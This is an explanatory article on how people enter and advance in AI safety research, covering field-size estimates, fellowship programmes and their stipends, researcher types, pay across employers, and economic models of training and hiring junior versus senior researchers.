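# Talent pipelines and career structure in AI safety research

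## How AI safety researchers enter the field and advance

AI safety research is work on preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals nobody intended. Technical researchers run experiments on AI models, study what happens inside them (interpretability) and develop ways to train, test and restrain them. Governance researchers study the laws, institutions and company policies that affect these risks. Universities teach little of this directly, so many people enter the field through short courses and fellowships, most of which began in the 2020s.

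### The size of the field

McAleese (2025) estimates in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers (FTEs) were doing technical AI safety in September 2025, and about 500 were doing governance, policy and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. He listed 67 active technical organisations and 49 non-technical ones, and guessed each one's headcount from its team page, LinkedIn and its published output. The largest technical organisation on his list is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, with 50 FTEs. Anthropic follows with 40, then METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, with 31. Most entries are much smaller, often a professor's group or a start-up of three to ten people.

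This method leaves people out. It doesn't count a professor whose group is not on the list, or a company engineer who spends a third of the week on safety. China has one entry on the technical list, a ten-person group at Peking University. Readers who commented on McAleese's post doubted the figures of 40 for Anthropic and 30 for Google DeepMind, and one put DeepMind's safety team above 40. Another noticed that his revisions of past years had all gone upwards, and estimated that the current count might be too low by 50 to 100%, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from a simpler model, in which every organisation has its present number of staff from the day it opened. The model therefore overstates staff numbers in the early years and understates growth. It yields 21% a year for technical staff, while a doubling in three years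 is about 26% a year. The technical headcount is probably a minimum. The non-technical one is harder to judge, because it includes broad institutes that study much besides AI risk.

Other estimates are roughly consistent. In January 2023 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that the field had around 400 people, three quarters of them technical, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. Its later guide, *AI safety fieldbuilding*, describes growth from a few dozen full-time people in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. Nobody seems to have published a full recount since McAleese's. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote in an undated comment that the people working on misalignment number "thousands rather than tens of thousands", and that newer estimates commissioned by 80,000 Hours were still unpublished. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that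 the safety staff at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

The 2025 figure is also becoming outdated. MATS, a non-profit that runs one of the largest research fellowships, had trained 446 fellows around the start of 2026, its co-executive director Ryan Kidd said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. By late summer MATS counted 631 alumni. Not all of them have jobs in the field, but the number of new trainees is large relative to the size of the workforce.

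### From a first course to a team of one's own

Career stages in AI safety are easiest to define by what a person can do unsupervised. A junior researcher, in roughly the first three years of research, needs regular supervision from someone who checks that the question is worth asking and notices when an experiment cannot answer it. A mid-career researcher runs projects without close supervision and can begin to supervise others. A senior researcher sets a team's research agenda, the questions it will pursue over years, and is responsible for the team's work.

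A computer science student might join a university AI safety group and then take an introductory course, such as the one from BlueDot Impact, which covers the main arguments and vocabulary. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that employers want coding skill, a deliverable with the applicant's name on it, and a reference from someone they trust. The student can produce the deliverable through a small independent project or a part-time mentored one, then include it in an application for a full-time fellowship.

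The selection process at MATS varies by mentor. Some mentors rely on CVs and a timed coding test. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, asks applicants to spend ten hours on a small research problem and present what they found, with AI tools allowed. Fellows' backgrounds vary. Their median age is 27, about a fifth have no bachelor's degree, and about 15% already hold a doctorate. According to MATS's *Winter 2026* programme page, fellows develop a research direction with a mentor and work more independently over time. They usually produce a paper, and many then stay for an extension of six to twelve months. By MATS's own count, three quarters of the fellows who graduated before 2026 now work in the field.

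New researchers typically start on somebody else's project. They build the tooling, run the experiments and bring the results to a supervisor, who decides what to do next. Whether they advance depends on their research taste, the judgment about which questions are worth pursuing and how to scope them. After a few years, they might own a project, choose its experiments, drop it if it fails, and supervise a fellow or a new colleague. They lead a team later, when an employer or a funder backs their own research agenda.

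Some people have advanced very quickly. Kidd names Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus among the MATS alumni who now lead organisations. MATS began in 2021, and both organisations date from 2023. Kidd was one of about five participants in the MATS pilot, joined its staff straight afterwards and has guided its strategy since 2022. Careers like these are possible because the field is young and has few established leaders, and they are a poor guide to how long advancement usually takes.

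Job titles are also a poor guide to a researcher's role or seniority. The AI Security Institute's 2026 *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert combines two titles that some employers keep separate. Several AI companies use "member of technical staff" for both new graduates and veterans. In universities, a "senior" research associate is usually a postdoctoral researcher on a fixed-term contract, who may be years away from setting a research agenda.

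### The programmes

Introductory courses take a few hours a week of reading and discussion and require no research experience. ARENA, a more technical course, teaches the machine-learning engineering that safety experiments require. Part-time projects come next. In SPAR, for example, a mentor supervises a small remote team whose members also study or work. Full-time fellowships add a stipend, an office and a cohort. MATS, LASR Labs, Pivotal, ERA and Astra run them, as does the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) on the governance side. GovAI can sponsor three-month visas for its next research cohort, according to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* page.

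Company fellowships resemble these, except that one company supplies all the mentors and chooses the research areas. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows pick one and shape it with them. Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. The program lasted six months for the first cohort and now lasts four.

| Programme | Length | Stipend | Compute budget |
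|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | up to $16,000 a month for technical work, $8,000 for other work |
| MATS extension | 6–12 months | $7,680 a month | continued support |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | $3,850 a week | about $15,000 a month |

The autumn terms come from MATS's call for its current cohort, which runs until 4 December 2026, and the winter and extension terms come from its call for the next cohort. Anthropic gave its weekly stipend in a job posting, and the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* listing included the same figure in July 2026. Anthropic's stipend comes to about $16,700 a month, more than two and a half times the MATS winter stipend, although MATS also covers housing, meals and travel. Neither programme is an ordinary job. MATS fellows receive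 grants from a third party, and Anthropic told its first applicants that it would not officially employ them.

A doctorate is the longest of these routes, taking three or four years in Britain and often five or more in the United States. It gives students time to learn how to choose a research question, which a twelve-week fellowship can hardly teach from scratch. Kidd advises many would-be applicants to stay in academia and finish the degree, because people who come to MATS with research experience do much better on average. In August 2026, MATS opened applications for a Residency of 6 to 24 months, which will take up to 30 experienced researchers a year, including some who are founding their own agenda or organisation.

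### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

How quickly someone advances also depends on what kind of researcher they are. In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS staff held anonymous interviews of between half an hour and two hours with 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. The resulting report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* by yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues, distinguishes three types of researcher.

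Iterators are strong experimentalists who work in short cycles, using the result of each experiment to choose the next. The report's main example is Ethan Perez of Anthropic. Iterators are useful early because a team with a backlog of experiments can give them work immediately. They build research taste by running many experiments and arguing with colleagues. Some never lead a team.

Connectors, such as Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris, link theoretical arguments about AI risk to experiments that could test them, and sometimes start a new line of research by doing so. They take a long time to train because they have to learn several rival models of the problem and then get experienced people, who have little time, to criticise their own. Inexperienced Connectors tend to contribute little. When asked whether the organisation could use another person with big ideas, one interviewee said there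 were already plenty of such people whose ideas were not very good.

Amplifiers know enough to do research but are best at managing people and projects or explaining the work. Many are research managers, who support and coordinate researchers without necessarily setting the research agenda. Unlike the other two types, amplifiers can learn most of their skills outside AI safety, in any job that involves running a team.

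yams and colleagues did not intend the types as strict classes, and found that experienced researchers often combine them. The proportions are the more useful part. Many interviewees wanted something like 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. One commenter objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. That seems right, and yams answered that the report had deliberately said little about the talent needed to found new organisations. The interviews are evidence about vacancies at the employers of 2024, and weak evidence about which people the field as a whole lacks.

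### Where researchers work, and what gets them promoted

**AI companies** offer open-ended employment and the highest pay. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that a junior software engineer earns about $350,000 a year and guessed, without private data, that people at mid-level and above on safety teams earn over a million. Researchers get little supervision. Kidd described managers at OpenAI with 10 to 20 direct reports and one person in Anthropic's alignment science team with 18. A manager with 18 reports cannot read everyone's results closely, so these teams look for people who will soon run their own work and manage others. In the 2024 interviews, company safety teams mostly wanted experienced Iterators who could also write good software in a huge codebase. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team disagreed in the comments, saying that the team considered managers its most important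 hire and depended heavily on research engineers. Google DeepMind has separate roles for research leads and people managers, so researchers can advance through either.

**Non-profits** depend on grants, so their job security depends on each funding round. Pay varies widely. Kidd believed that METR offered more than $300,000 for most roles, while research scientists at FAR.AI, a research non-profit, earned roughly $100,000 to $170,000, perhaps more by now. In an organisation of fewer than ten people, the founder usually sets the agenda and supervises everyone, so there are no positions between junior staff and the founder. Organisations add a layer of managers at around 20 staff, and many promote people who have been there a year or more. Leaders who spoke to yams and colleagues thought that strong research vision tended to come with an unwillingness to compromise, and they preferred cooperative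 people for management posts.

**Universities** have the most formal career ladder, from doctoral student to postdoctoral researcher to faculty member. A professor supervises the first two, and contracts are fixed-term until a researcher gets a permanent post. Promotion depends mainly on publications and grants won. Academic interviewees in 2024 valued Connectors more than companies or small non-profits did, especially Connectors who could relate today's language models to the older literature on AI. Pay is low for the field. In September 2026, the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute with grades much like a university's, offered £45,505 to £51,465 for a research associate and £57,000 to £58,482 for a senior research associate on a fixed-term AI post outside safety.

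**Government institutes** come in between. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, AISI* advert lists £85,000 to £135,000, and the bottom of that range is about 45% above the top of the Turing's. AISI is part of the British government, where a contract may be permanent, fixed-term or a secondment from another employer. Researchers report to a more senior official or researcher, and they generally have to compete for an advertised vacancy to move up a civil service grade.

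**Independent researchers** live on fixed-term grants from funders such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) or the Long-Term Future Fund. They have no line manager or job grades, so they advance through their published work and the people who will vouch for it. Funders told yams and colleagues that they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals within a few established lines of research and fewer speculative new agendas. Independent research suits people who can already work unsupervised. Junior researchers have to find supervision informally, from experienced people willing to read their drafts, unless their funding comes with a mentor, as it does in the MATS extension.

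## The case for hiring juniors continuously

The case for hiring juniors every year is that mid-career researchers take years to develop. An AI safety fellowship lasts a few months, and people do most of the learning at work, beside more experienced colleagues. An employer that stops hiring juniors saves on salaries and supervisors' time right away. It still has people to promote for about three years, because they joined before the halt. After that it runs out, and it can't fix the shortage quickly because new hires need about three years of experience first.

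Some of what juniors learn is also what economists call tacit knowledge, skill that its owner can use but cannot fully write down. Research taste seems to be an example. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) models an economy where novices acquire tacit knowledge only by working beside an expert, and end up exactly as skilled as that expert. In this model, better automation of entry-level tasks raises output at once but can slow growth afterwards, even if as many novices have jobs as before, because some of them now work for weaker experts. So it matters whom juniors work for as well as how many there are, although Ide concedes that there is little direct evidence of novices moving to weaker experts in this way.

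### A two-year halt, year by year

A hypothetical field hires 100 juniors a year and loses 10% of every cohort annually. People are junior for three years and mid-career for five, and then become senior. These round numbers are illustrative, not estimates for AI safety.

Of the 100 people who join in a given year, 90 remain after one year, 81 after two and 73 after three, when they become mid-career. The cohort then shrinks to 66, 59, 53 and 48 over the next four years. A steady field always has one cohort at each of the five mid-career sizes, so its mid-career group is 73 + 66 + 59 + 53 + 48 = 299 people.

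Suppose the field hires nobody in years zero and one, then goes back to hiring 100 people a year. The first missing cohort would have brought 73 people into mid-career in year three, so the mid-career group is 73 short, at 226. In year four, the second missing cohort would have added another 73, and the first would have shrunk to 66, so the group is 139 short, at 160. The gap then narrows slowly, but only because the missing cohorts would have kept shrinking anyway. They would have moved on to senior posts in years eight and nine, so the mid-career group returns to full size in year nine.

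| Year | Juniors | Mid-career | Juniors per mid-career researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the halt | 271 | 299 | 0.9 |
| 0 (no hiring) | 171 | 299 | 0.6 |
| 1 (no hiring) | 81 | 299 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 299 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 190 | 226 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 271 | 160 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 271 | 174 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 271 | 186 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 271 | 198 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 271 | 251 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 271 | 299 | 0.9 |

Headcount is a poor measure of the shortage. The mid-career group is smallest in year four, but by then the number of juniors is back to normal and the two groups combined have been growing since year two. In year nine the shortage moves from the mid-career stage to the senior stage, and the field is then short of about 80 senior researchers.

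Nuclear engineering and air traffic control have both been through hiring halts. McAleese's estimates for AI safety show growth since 2022, so a halt is probably not why the field is short of mid-career people today. Growth can cause a similar shortage, because the mid-career people in a growing field come from the smaller cohorts hired several years earlier. If hiring rises by 21% a year, McAleese's growth rate for technical staff, the rules above give about 1.9 juniors for every mid-career researcher, which is twice the figure under steady hiring and slightly worse than the figure for year four. A halt now would relieve supervisors for a while but later add a second shortage to the first.

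### Why catching up is slow

An employer that notices the shortage in year four might hire 200 juniors instead of 100. They would reach mid-career in year seven, and somebody would have to supervise them until then. Suppose each mid-career researcher can supervise one junior, slightly more than the usual 0.9. In year four the field has 160 mid-career researchers and 171 juniors from the previous two years' hiring, so its supervisors are already over the limit. If the field kept strictly to the limit, it would hire nobody that year, and this third missing cohort would reduce the mid-career group to about 125 in year seven, well below the first trough. That is an extreme case, because senior researchers supervise too and limits are flexible in practice. Still, the best time to catch up was year two, when the mid-career group was still at full strength and had no juniors to supervise, but no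 shortage was visible then.

*Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar echo in a fuller model of how AI affects firms. In the model, firms freeze junior hiring when AI makes workers more productive. Too few people then qualify as seniors, so firms hire many juniors at once, and a few years later they have more seniors than they need. If the initial shock is large enough, hiring swings back and forth before it settles. The paper calls people who look for a first job during the freeze a "lost cohort". People who enter the job market just after them benefit from the shortage.

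*Congestion in Onboarding Workers and Sticky R&D* (Bloesch and Weber, 2023) has data from software on how quickly supervision gets worse as juniors are added. It covers contributors to 36,537 open-source projects on GitHub, where established members comment on newcomers' code before accepting it. Newcomers counted as established after six months on a project, or once they started reviewing other people's code. About 47% of newcomers became established when there were very few of them per established member, and closer to 40% did when there was one per established member. With J juniors and S seniors, the share who become established is roughly 0.47 − 0.07 × J/S.

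With the cohort model's ratios, that formula gives a share of about 41% in normal times and 35% in year four. The loss is real but mild compared with the hard limit above. Even the 35% figure extrapolates beyond most of the data, which come from projects with fewer juniors than seniors, and the curve seems to flatten past that point. On the other hand, newcomers may tend to join a project when joining is easy, which would hide some of the congestion.

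Supervising research is probably harder than reviewing code. In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*. They said that a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality drops, and that organisations therefore hire people who need hardly any supervision. The write-up summarises impressions and gives no figure for the limit.

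### Who pays for the training

Employers may train too few people even when supervisors are available, because rivals can hire the people they train. Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, distinguishes specific training, which makes a worker more productive only at the firm that provides it, from general training, which is useful at other firms too. Learning a company's internal codebase is mostly specific training. A machinist who learns the trade in the army and then works in a steel plant has had general training. After general training, rivals will offer the worker's full new value, and the firm that provided the training has to match them, so it earns no return on it.

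Becker concludes that a firm in a competitive labour market will provide general training only if it bears none of the cost. The trainee pays instead, by accepting a lower wage:

W₀ = MP₀ − k

Here W₀ is the wage during training, MP₀ is the value of what the trainee produces in that time, and k is what the firm spends on the training. A junior whose experiments are worth $150,000 a year and whose supervision costs $60,000 would earn $90,000.

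So poaching alone doesn't lead to too little training. In Becker's market, trainees buy as much training as is worth having, unless they can't afford it. If supervision costs more than the junior produces, the formula gives a negative wage, and few people at the start of a career can pay an employer to take them on. Borrowing is also difficult because, as Ide points out, outsiders cannot verify tacit knowledge and a lender cannot repossess it. Wages therefore stop at zero, and the experts everyone wants to learn from have too little reason to keep training posts that would be worthwhile for the novices.

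Professional firms have traditionally covered the cost of training juniors by giving them routine work that clients pay for. In *The AI Becker problem*, published by Silicon Continent, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts, which the associate learns from. If AI reviews the contracts, training costs as much as before, but the firm no longer has those fees to cover it. Apprenticeships could still survive. Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, model careers in which AI does part of the novice's work but may also make the expert more productive. Rayo described this to Kellogg Insight (2026) as a race between an effect that shrinks the profit from taking on an apprentice and one that increases it.

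Booth and Zoega note in *Is Wage Compression a Necessary Condition for Firm Financed General Training?* that, in practice, firms often pay for general training. Acemoglu and Pischke (1998) explain in *Why Do Firms Train?* that after a year or two, a firm can tell which of its trainees are good, but its rivals can't. The rivals therefore offer the good ones less than they are worth, and the firm can keep them for less than they produce. That margin pays for the training. The theory allows for two stable situations, one with few quits, wide margins and a lot of training, and another with many quits, thin margins and little training.

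*The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, by Acemoglu and Pischke, presents a more general version, which needs only some friction that makes changing jobs costly. Suppose a worker with training τ produces f(τ) but could earn only f(τ) − Δ(τ) elsewhere. The employer pays the lower amount and keeps Δ(τ). If Δ is the same at every level of skill, the employer gains nothing from more training. If Δ grows with skill, pay rises more slowly than productivity, which economists call wage compression, and it is worth it for the employer to pay for some training. Booth and Zoega show that wage compression makes firms more willing to train workers, but that firms can have reason to train them without it.

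### A shared pool of seniors

Software engineers have made the same argument about their own profession. Murphy, in *AI didn't kill your junior pipeline. You did*, writes that a company that cuts junior hiring is borrowing seniors from a pool that the whole industry has to fill. Friebel and colleagues' basic model makes this precise. A firm in it can always hire trained seniors at the going wage, so its own junior hiring this year makes no difference to its profits next year. For the whole labour market, however, the number of seniors obeys this rule:

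seniors next year = (1 − d_h) × seniors now + (1 − d_l) × q × juniors now

The terms d_h and d_l are the shares of seniors and juniors who leave, and q is a working junior's chance of qualifying in a given year. Each firm takes the left-hand side as given, although all the firms' hiring together determines it.

*Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, by the Microsoft executives Russinovich and Hanselman, makes the engineers' case most fully. InfoQ's *Microsoft's Russinovich and Hanselman Warn AI Is Hollowing out the Junior Developer* (2026) describes it as a peer-reviewed opinion piece. Russinovich and Hanselman argue that AI coding agents multiply the output of experienced engineers but slow beginners down, because beginners can't tell when the agent is wrong. In one of their examples, a program crashed because of a timing fault, and the agent inserted a pause, which left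 the fault in place. A beginner who saw the tests pass might well have accepted the fix. Companies therefore have an incentive to "Hire seniors, automate juniors", and if they all do so, nobody learns to spot bad fixes.

Russinovich and Hanselman want companies to keep hiring juniors, accept that this reduces a team's capacity at first, and give each trained mentor three to five of them for at least a year. Software teams commonly have about ten juniors per lead, so the plan needs two or three times as many mentors for the same intake. Their proposed ratio is an estimate, and they report no trial of it. They explain what the profession needs better than why any single company would pay for it. Their proposal doesn't remove the advantage a company gains by hiring engineers its rivals have trained.

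*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) adds a reason to think this wave of automation is different. Cash machines and office software took over particular tasks but left people other ways into the surrounding occupation, whereas companies often use current AI for the entry-level work itself. In *The Bet On Juniors Just Got Better*, the engineer Beck disputes the premise that juniors have become a worse investment, arguing that AI tools can make hiring them more profitable if employers change how they go about it. Juniors who cover their own costs sooner would reduce the free-rider problem. But if they also become seniors faster, Friebel and colleagues' model implies that firms will permanently need fewer juniors for each senior.

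### Which account fits AI safety

Most of what a junior learns in AI safety is general in Becker's sense, since knowing how to design a sound experiment is useful at any organisation. The main exception is production engineering inside AI companies, and Teichman's interviewees said that companies fill those roles largely from their existing engineers. Trained people also have strong reasons to move. Kidd estimates that experienced safety staff at AI companies earn several times what the non-profit FAR.AI pays its researchers. Becker's account therefore fits the non-profits fairly well, since they can't expect to train someone from scratch and then recover the cost by paying them less than they could earn elsewhere.

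Company fellowships seem to fit Acemoglu and Pischke's theory about private knowledge better. Hiring managers told MATS Research that they learn far more from having worked with someone, or from a trusted colleague's strong endorsement, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. A company that hosts a fellow for four months gets that knowledge before its rivals do. Some interviewees wanted every fellow to leave with a standardised evaluation from the mentor. That would help fellows, as well as small organisations that a hiring mistake would hurt badly. But it would also share with rivals the knowledge that, on this theory, makes hosting fellows worthwhile for the company.

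Neither theory covers an employer that is glad when staff leave. The director of a non-profit may count a researcher's move to a company's safety team as a success if the researcher can do more good there. A shared mission makes poaching less of a problem, but the director still has to finish the year's research with the remaining staff, and not everyone in the field thinks that work inside AI companies reduces risk.

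Shared funders probably matter more. MATS Research acknowledges donations from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. A funder that supports both the training and several employers benefits whichever of those employers hires the trainee, so it has a reason to pay for training when no single employer does. Outside stipends also get around Ide's zero limit. The host pays the fellow nothing, and a funder could even pay the host for its supervisors' hours.

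Paying stipends is the easier part of training juniors. Training also takes time from people who would otherwise be doing research. That time is scarce, and grants don't increase the number of such people in the short run. Funders are also stretched. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the number of grantmakers working on AI safety worldwide at a few dozen, often quite junior. The AI companies, which pay the most for trained people, don't depend on these funders.

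AI safety organisations may hire selectively because they are free-riding on each other's training, because they have no supervisors to spare, or both. Interviewees cited the lack of supervisors. Paying employers to train people would reduce free-riding but do little about the supervisor shortage, and the interviews aren't enough to determine how much each problem contributes.

### What juniors contribute now

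Continuous hiring is only partly an investment in the future, because juniors do a good deal of useful work before their third year. Their clearest contribution is running experiments. Teichman found that technical employers still strongly prefer Iterators, and a capable junior can do much of an Iterator's work once somebody else has picked the question. Like contract review for junior lawyers, this work makes up for part of the effort of supervising them. This benefit may not last, since the organisations Teichman interviewed expected to need less junior technical execution within two to five years.

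Replication is a sensible early project for similar reasons. The supervisor knows roughly what to expect from the published result, so mistakes are easier to catch, and the field learns whether a finding holds up on other models. Senior researchers have less to gain from repeating someone else's experiment, so a field that hired only them might check fewer findings.

The evidence that juniors bring new ideas is weaker. Newcomers have no research agenda to defend, and a few, like Hobbhahn and Hoogland, have gone on to lead new organisations. But these are the successes people remember, and at least one employer in the 2024 interviews saw no shortage of people with big ideas.

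### If promotion times vary and outsiders can join

The cohort model promotes everyone after exactly three years and lets nobody in from outside. Both assumptions are unrealistic and make the dip look sharper than it would be. Friebel and colleagues instead give each junior a yearly chance of qualifying. We can do the same here by having a third of the remaining juniors become mid-career each year and a fifth of the remaining mid-career group become senior, which keeps the typical times in those stages at about three and five years. The mid-career group then settles at about 268. After the same two-year halt, it reaches its lowest point in year three, at about 189. This is 30% below normal, compared with 46% in the cohort model. Recovery takes longer, though, and in year nine the group is still about 9% short. In both models, the field loses the equivalent of two full years of its mid-career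 group's work.

Employers can also promote people early. If everyone hired in year two moved up after two years instead of three, the mid-career group in year four would have 241 people rather than 160. But people with two years' experience would then supervise the next intake, and some would not be ready to do so.

Hiring from outside could do much more. Hiring 73 people with the right skills at mid-career level in year three, and another 73 in year four, would prevent the dip entirely. They would have to come from outside the field, because an AI safety organisation that hires from another one only moves the gap there. They would also have to be about as useful as the people they replace. When Friebel and colleagues assume that seniors promoted from within are more productive than those hired from outside, firms in their model stop hiring seniors externally, and a broken pipeline then lowers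 the firm's value. Outsiders should be easier to use in AI safety than in that model, because most of the skills are general, but it is uncertain how many there are and how soon they could supervise others. The argument for juniors also depends on having enough time. If AI takes over most research within three years, a junior hired today will contribute only the work they finish before then.

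## The case for hiring senior researchers first

The opposing view is based on that deadline and the shortage of supervisors. An employer with nobody free to supervise should hire someone who can work alone from the first week, which in practice means a mid-career or senior researcher. Juniors may well become just as good, but on this view that would take too long, and until then they take up the time of the people whose work matters most.

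The strongest form of the argument is that an organisation that wants both senior and junior researchers should usually hire the senior ones first, because they add to supervision capacity and juniors use it. Suppose each junior takes 20% of a supervisor's time. A research lead with four juniors has one day a week left for research. If the organisation hires a second lead, each lead can supervise two juniors and have three days a week for research.

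### What employers told MATS

Much of the evidence for the supervision shortage comes from Teichman's 23 interviews for MATS in late 2025. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organisations, which included AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety organisations, think tanks, government bodies and funders. The interviewees were mostly founders, team or programme leads and hiring managers. Most of the interviews were about technical work, so the findings on governance come from fewer interviews. Teichman conducted and analysed all the interviews himself. He reports only overall impressions, so readers can't tell how many interviewees made a given point.

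Technical organisations can't grow on money alone because supervisors are scarce, and expanding quickly risks overwhelming the supervisors they have. Employers therefore become what Teichman calls hyper-selective, and turn down juniors who might have done well with a year or two of help.

That also explains why employers care so much about having worked with a candidate. A bad hire uses up supervision that the team can't replace. The employer most needs to know how the candidate works without help, and it's hard to tell from a published paper how much of the thinking came from a supervisor. Academic references are no better because, in the study's words, "every professor says their students are brilliant". A colleague who has watched the candidate choose between experiments and recover from a failed one knows much more. Even a fellowship may be too short, since some employers said three months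 often wasn't enough to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

The surest way to get a job with experienced safety researchers is to have already worked with some, which is somewhat circular. Fellowships are the usual way in, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes unpublished research that found many of them accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

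MATS has an interest in these findings because it runs a fellowship, and its study concludes that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring. The same post asks for donations. The finding that senior people are scarce is less convenient for an organisation that mostly trains early-career researchers, although it supports the residency for experienced researchers that MATS has since opened. There is little independent confirmation. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches the same conclusion, but its author warns that most of the review relies heavily on MATS and Ryan Kidd. She also cites supporting research by BlueDot, another training organisation.

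A reader commenting on *New talent is coming to AI safety: what happens next* instead attributes the selectivity to poor hiring practice. According to the commenter, staff without recruitment expertise do the hiring alongside their other work, have no agreed description of a good candidate, and avoid risk by choosing people they already know. If so, they would prefer familiar candidates even where supervisors had time to spare.

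The supervision shortage is probably real at small technical organisations, where one or two people supervise everybody, but it is a weaker explanation for the whole field's selectivity. Teichman found that a few larger organisations had clear capacity to grow but couldn't because of internal limits on headcount. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which could mean that too few applicants are good enough or that selectors are too cautious.

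### When a junior hire pays back

A rough calculation shows the combined effect of too few supervisors and too little time. Suppose a junior takes 20% of a supervisor's time for two years, and a year of the supervisor's own research is worth three years of a normal researcher's. The junior produces nothing useful in the first year, half a normal researcher's output in the second, and a normal researcher's full output after that. These numbers are illustrative guesses, like those in the cohort model.

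Supervision then takes 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 researcher-years annually. After one year the field is 0.6 researcher-years worse off than if nobody had taken the job. In the second year the junior produces 0.5 researcher-years and uses another 0.6 in supervision, so the deficit grows to 0.7. From then on, the junior needs no supervision and adds one researcher-year annually, which makes up the deficit 2.7 years after the hire. For someone who starts in December 2026, that is August 2029.

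More generally, the payback time in years is

T = 2 + 2sv − h

where s is the share of the supervisor's time, v is the value of the supervisor's year in researcher-years, and h is the junior's output in the second year. The formula applies when the first year yields nothing and payback comes after the second. The table also includes cases outside those limits, worked out year by year.

| Assumption changed | Payback time | Date |
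|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 years | August 2029 |
| Supervisor's year worth one researcher-year | 1.7 years | August 2028 |
| Supervisor's year worth five researcher-years | 3.5 years | June 2030 |
| Junior takes 10% of the supervisor's time | 2.1 years | January 2029 |
| Supervision lasts three years | 3.3 years | March 2030 |
| One junior in four leaves the field after two years | 2.9 years | November 2029 |
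| Half output in year one, full output from year two | 1.3 years | March 2028 |

The original assumptions are pessimistic about a junior researcher's first year. MATS fellows usually produce a paper within months, and a good one who moves straight into a job should produce something useful in the first year. If Beck is right that AI tools make juniors productive sooner, the last row may be more accurate. But two years of supervision is short, since junior researchers typically need about three.

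The case for hiring senior researchers first depends heavily on the value of a year of the supervisor's time, which is the hardest number to estimate. That value is probably highest for the few people who can set a new research agenda. It is also higher if the next two years of safety research matter more than later years, because supervision then takes time from the best researchers when their own work is worth most.

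Even if a junior's work eventually makes up for the supervision they needed, the employer might have done better by hiring someone else. An independent researcher who needs no supervision and produces one researcher-year annually from the start ends up 2.7 researcher-years ahead of the junior, who never catches up while both stay. On these assumptions, an employer should leave a post empty for up to 2.7 years rather than hire the junior, if it could then fill the post with an independent researcher. That seems extreme, but it helps explain why a sensible employer might turn down promising juniors and keep advertising.

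The calculation also omits the supervision that the junior researcher can eventually give others. An independent researcher can supervise people immediately, but someone had to train that researcher too.

### How much time forecasters expect

Whether August 2029 is soon enough depends on when AI could do the research itself. Published forecasts range from 2027 into the 2030s, partly because forecasters predict different milestones.

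The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its AI 2027 scenario, has mostly tracked a milestone it calls the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

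In August, the AI Futures Project added a simpler way to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed for an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. The starting values come partly from surveys of Anthropic employees, who the group thinks probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, was less confident and gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All the August forecasts assumed that progress would be as fast as is technically feasible.

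An automated coder would take over much of a junior's early work, but someone would still have to decide which experiments to run, so the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher better marks the end of the payback period. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define that arrival roughly as the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. On 10 November they wrote that they all expect it in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

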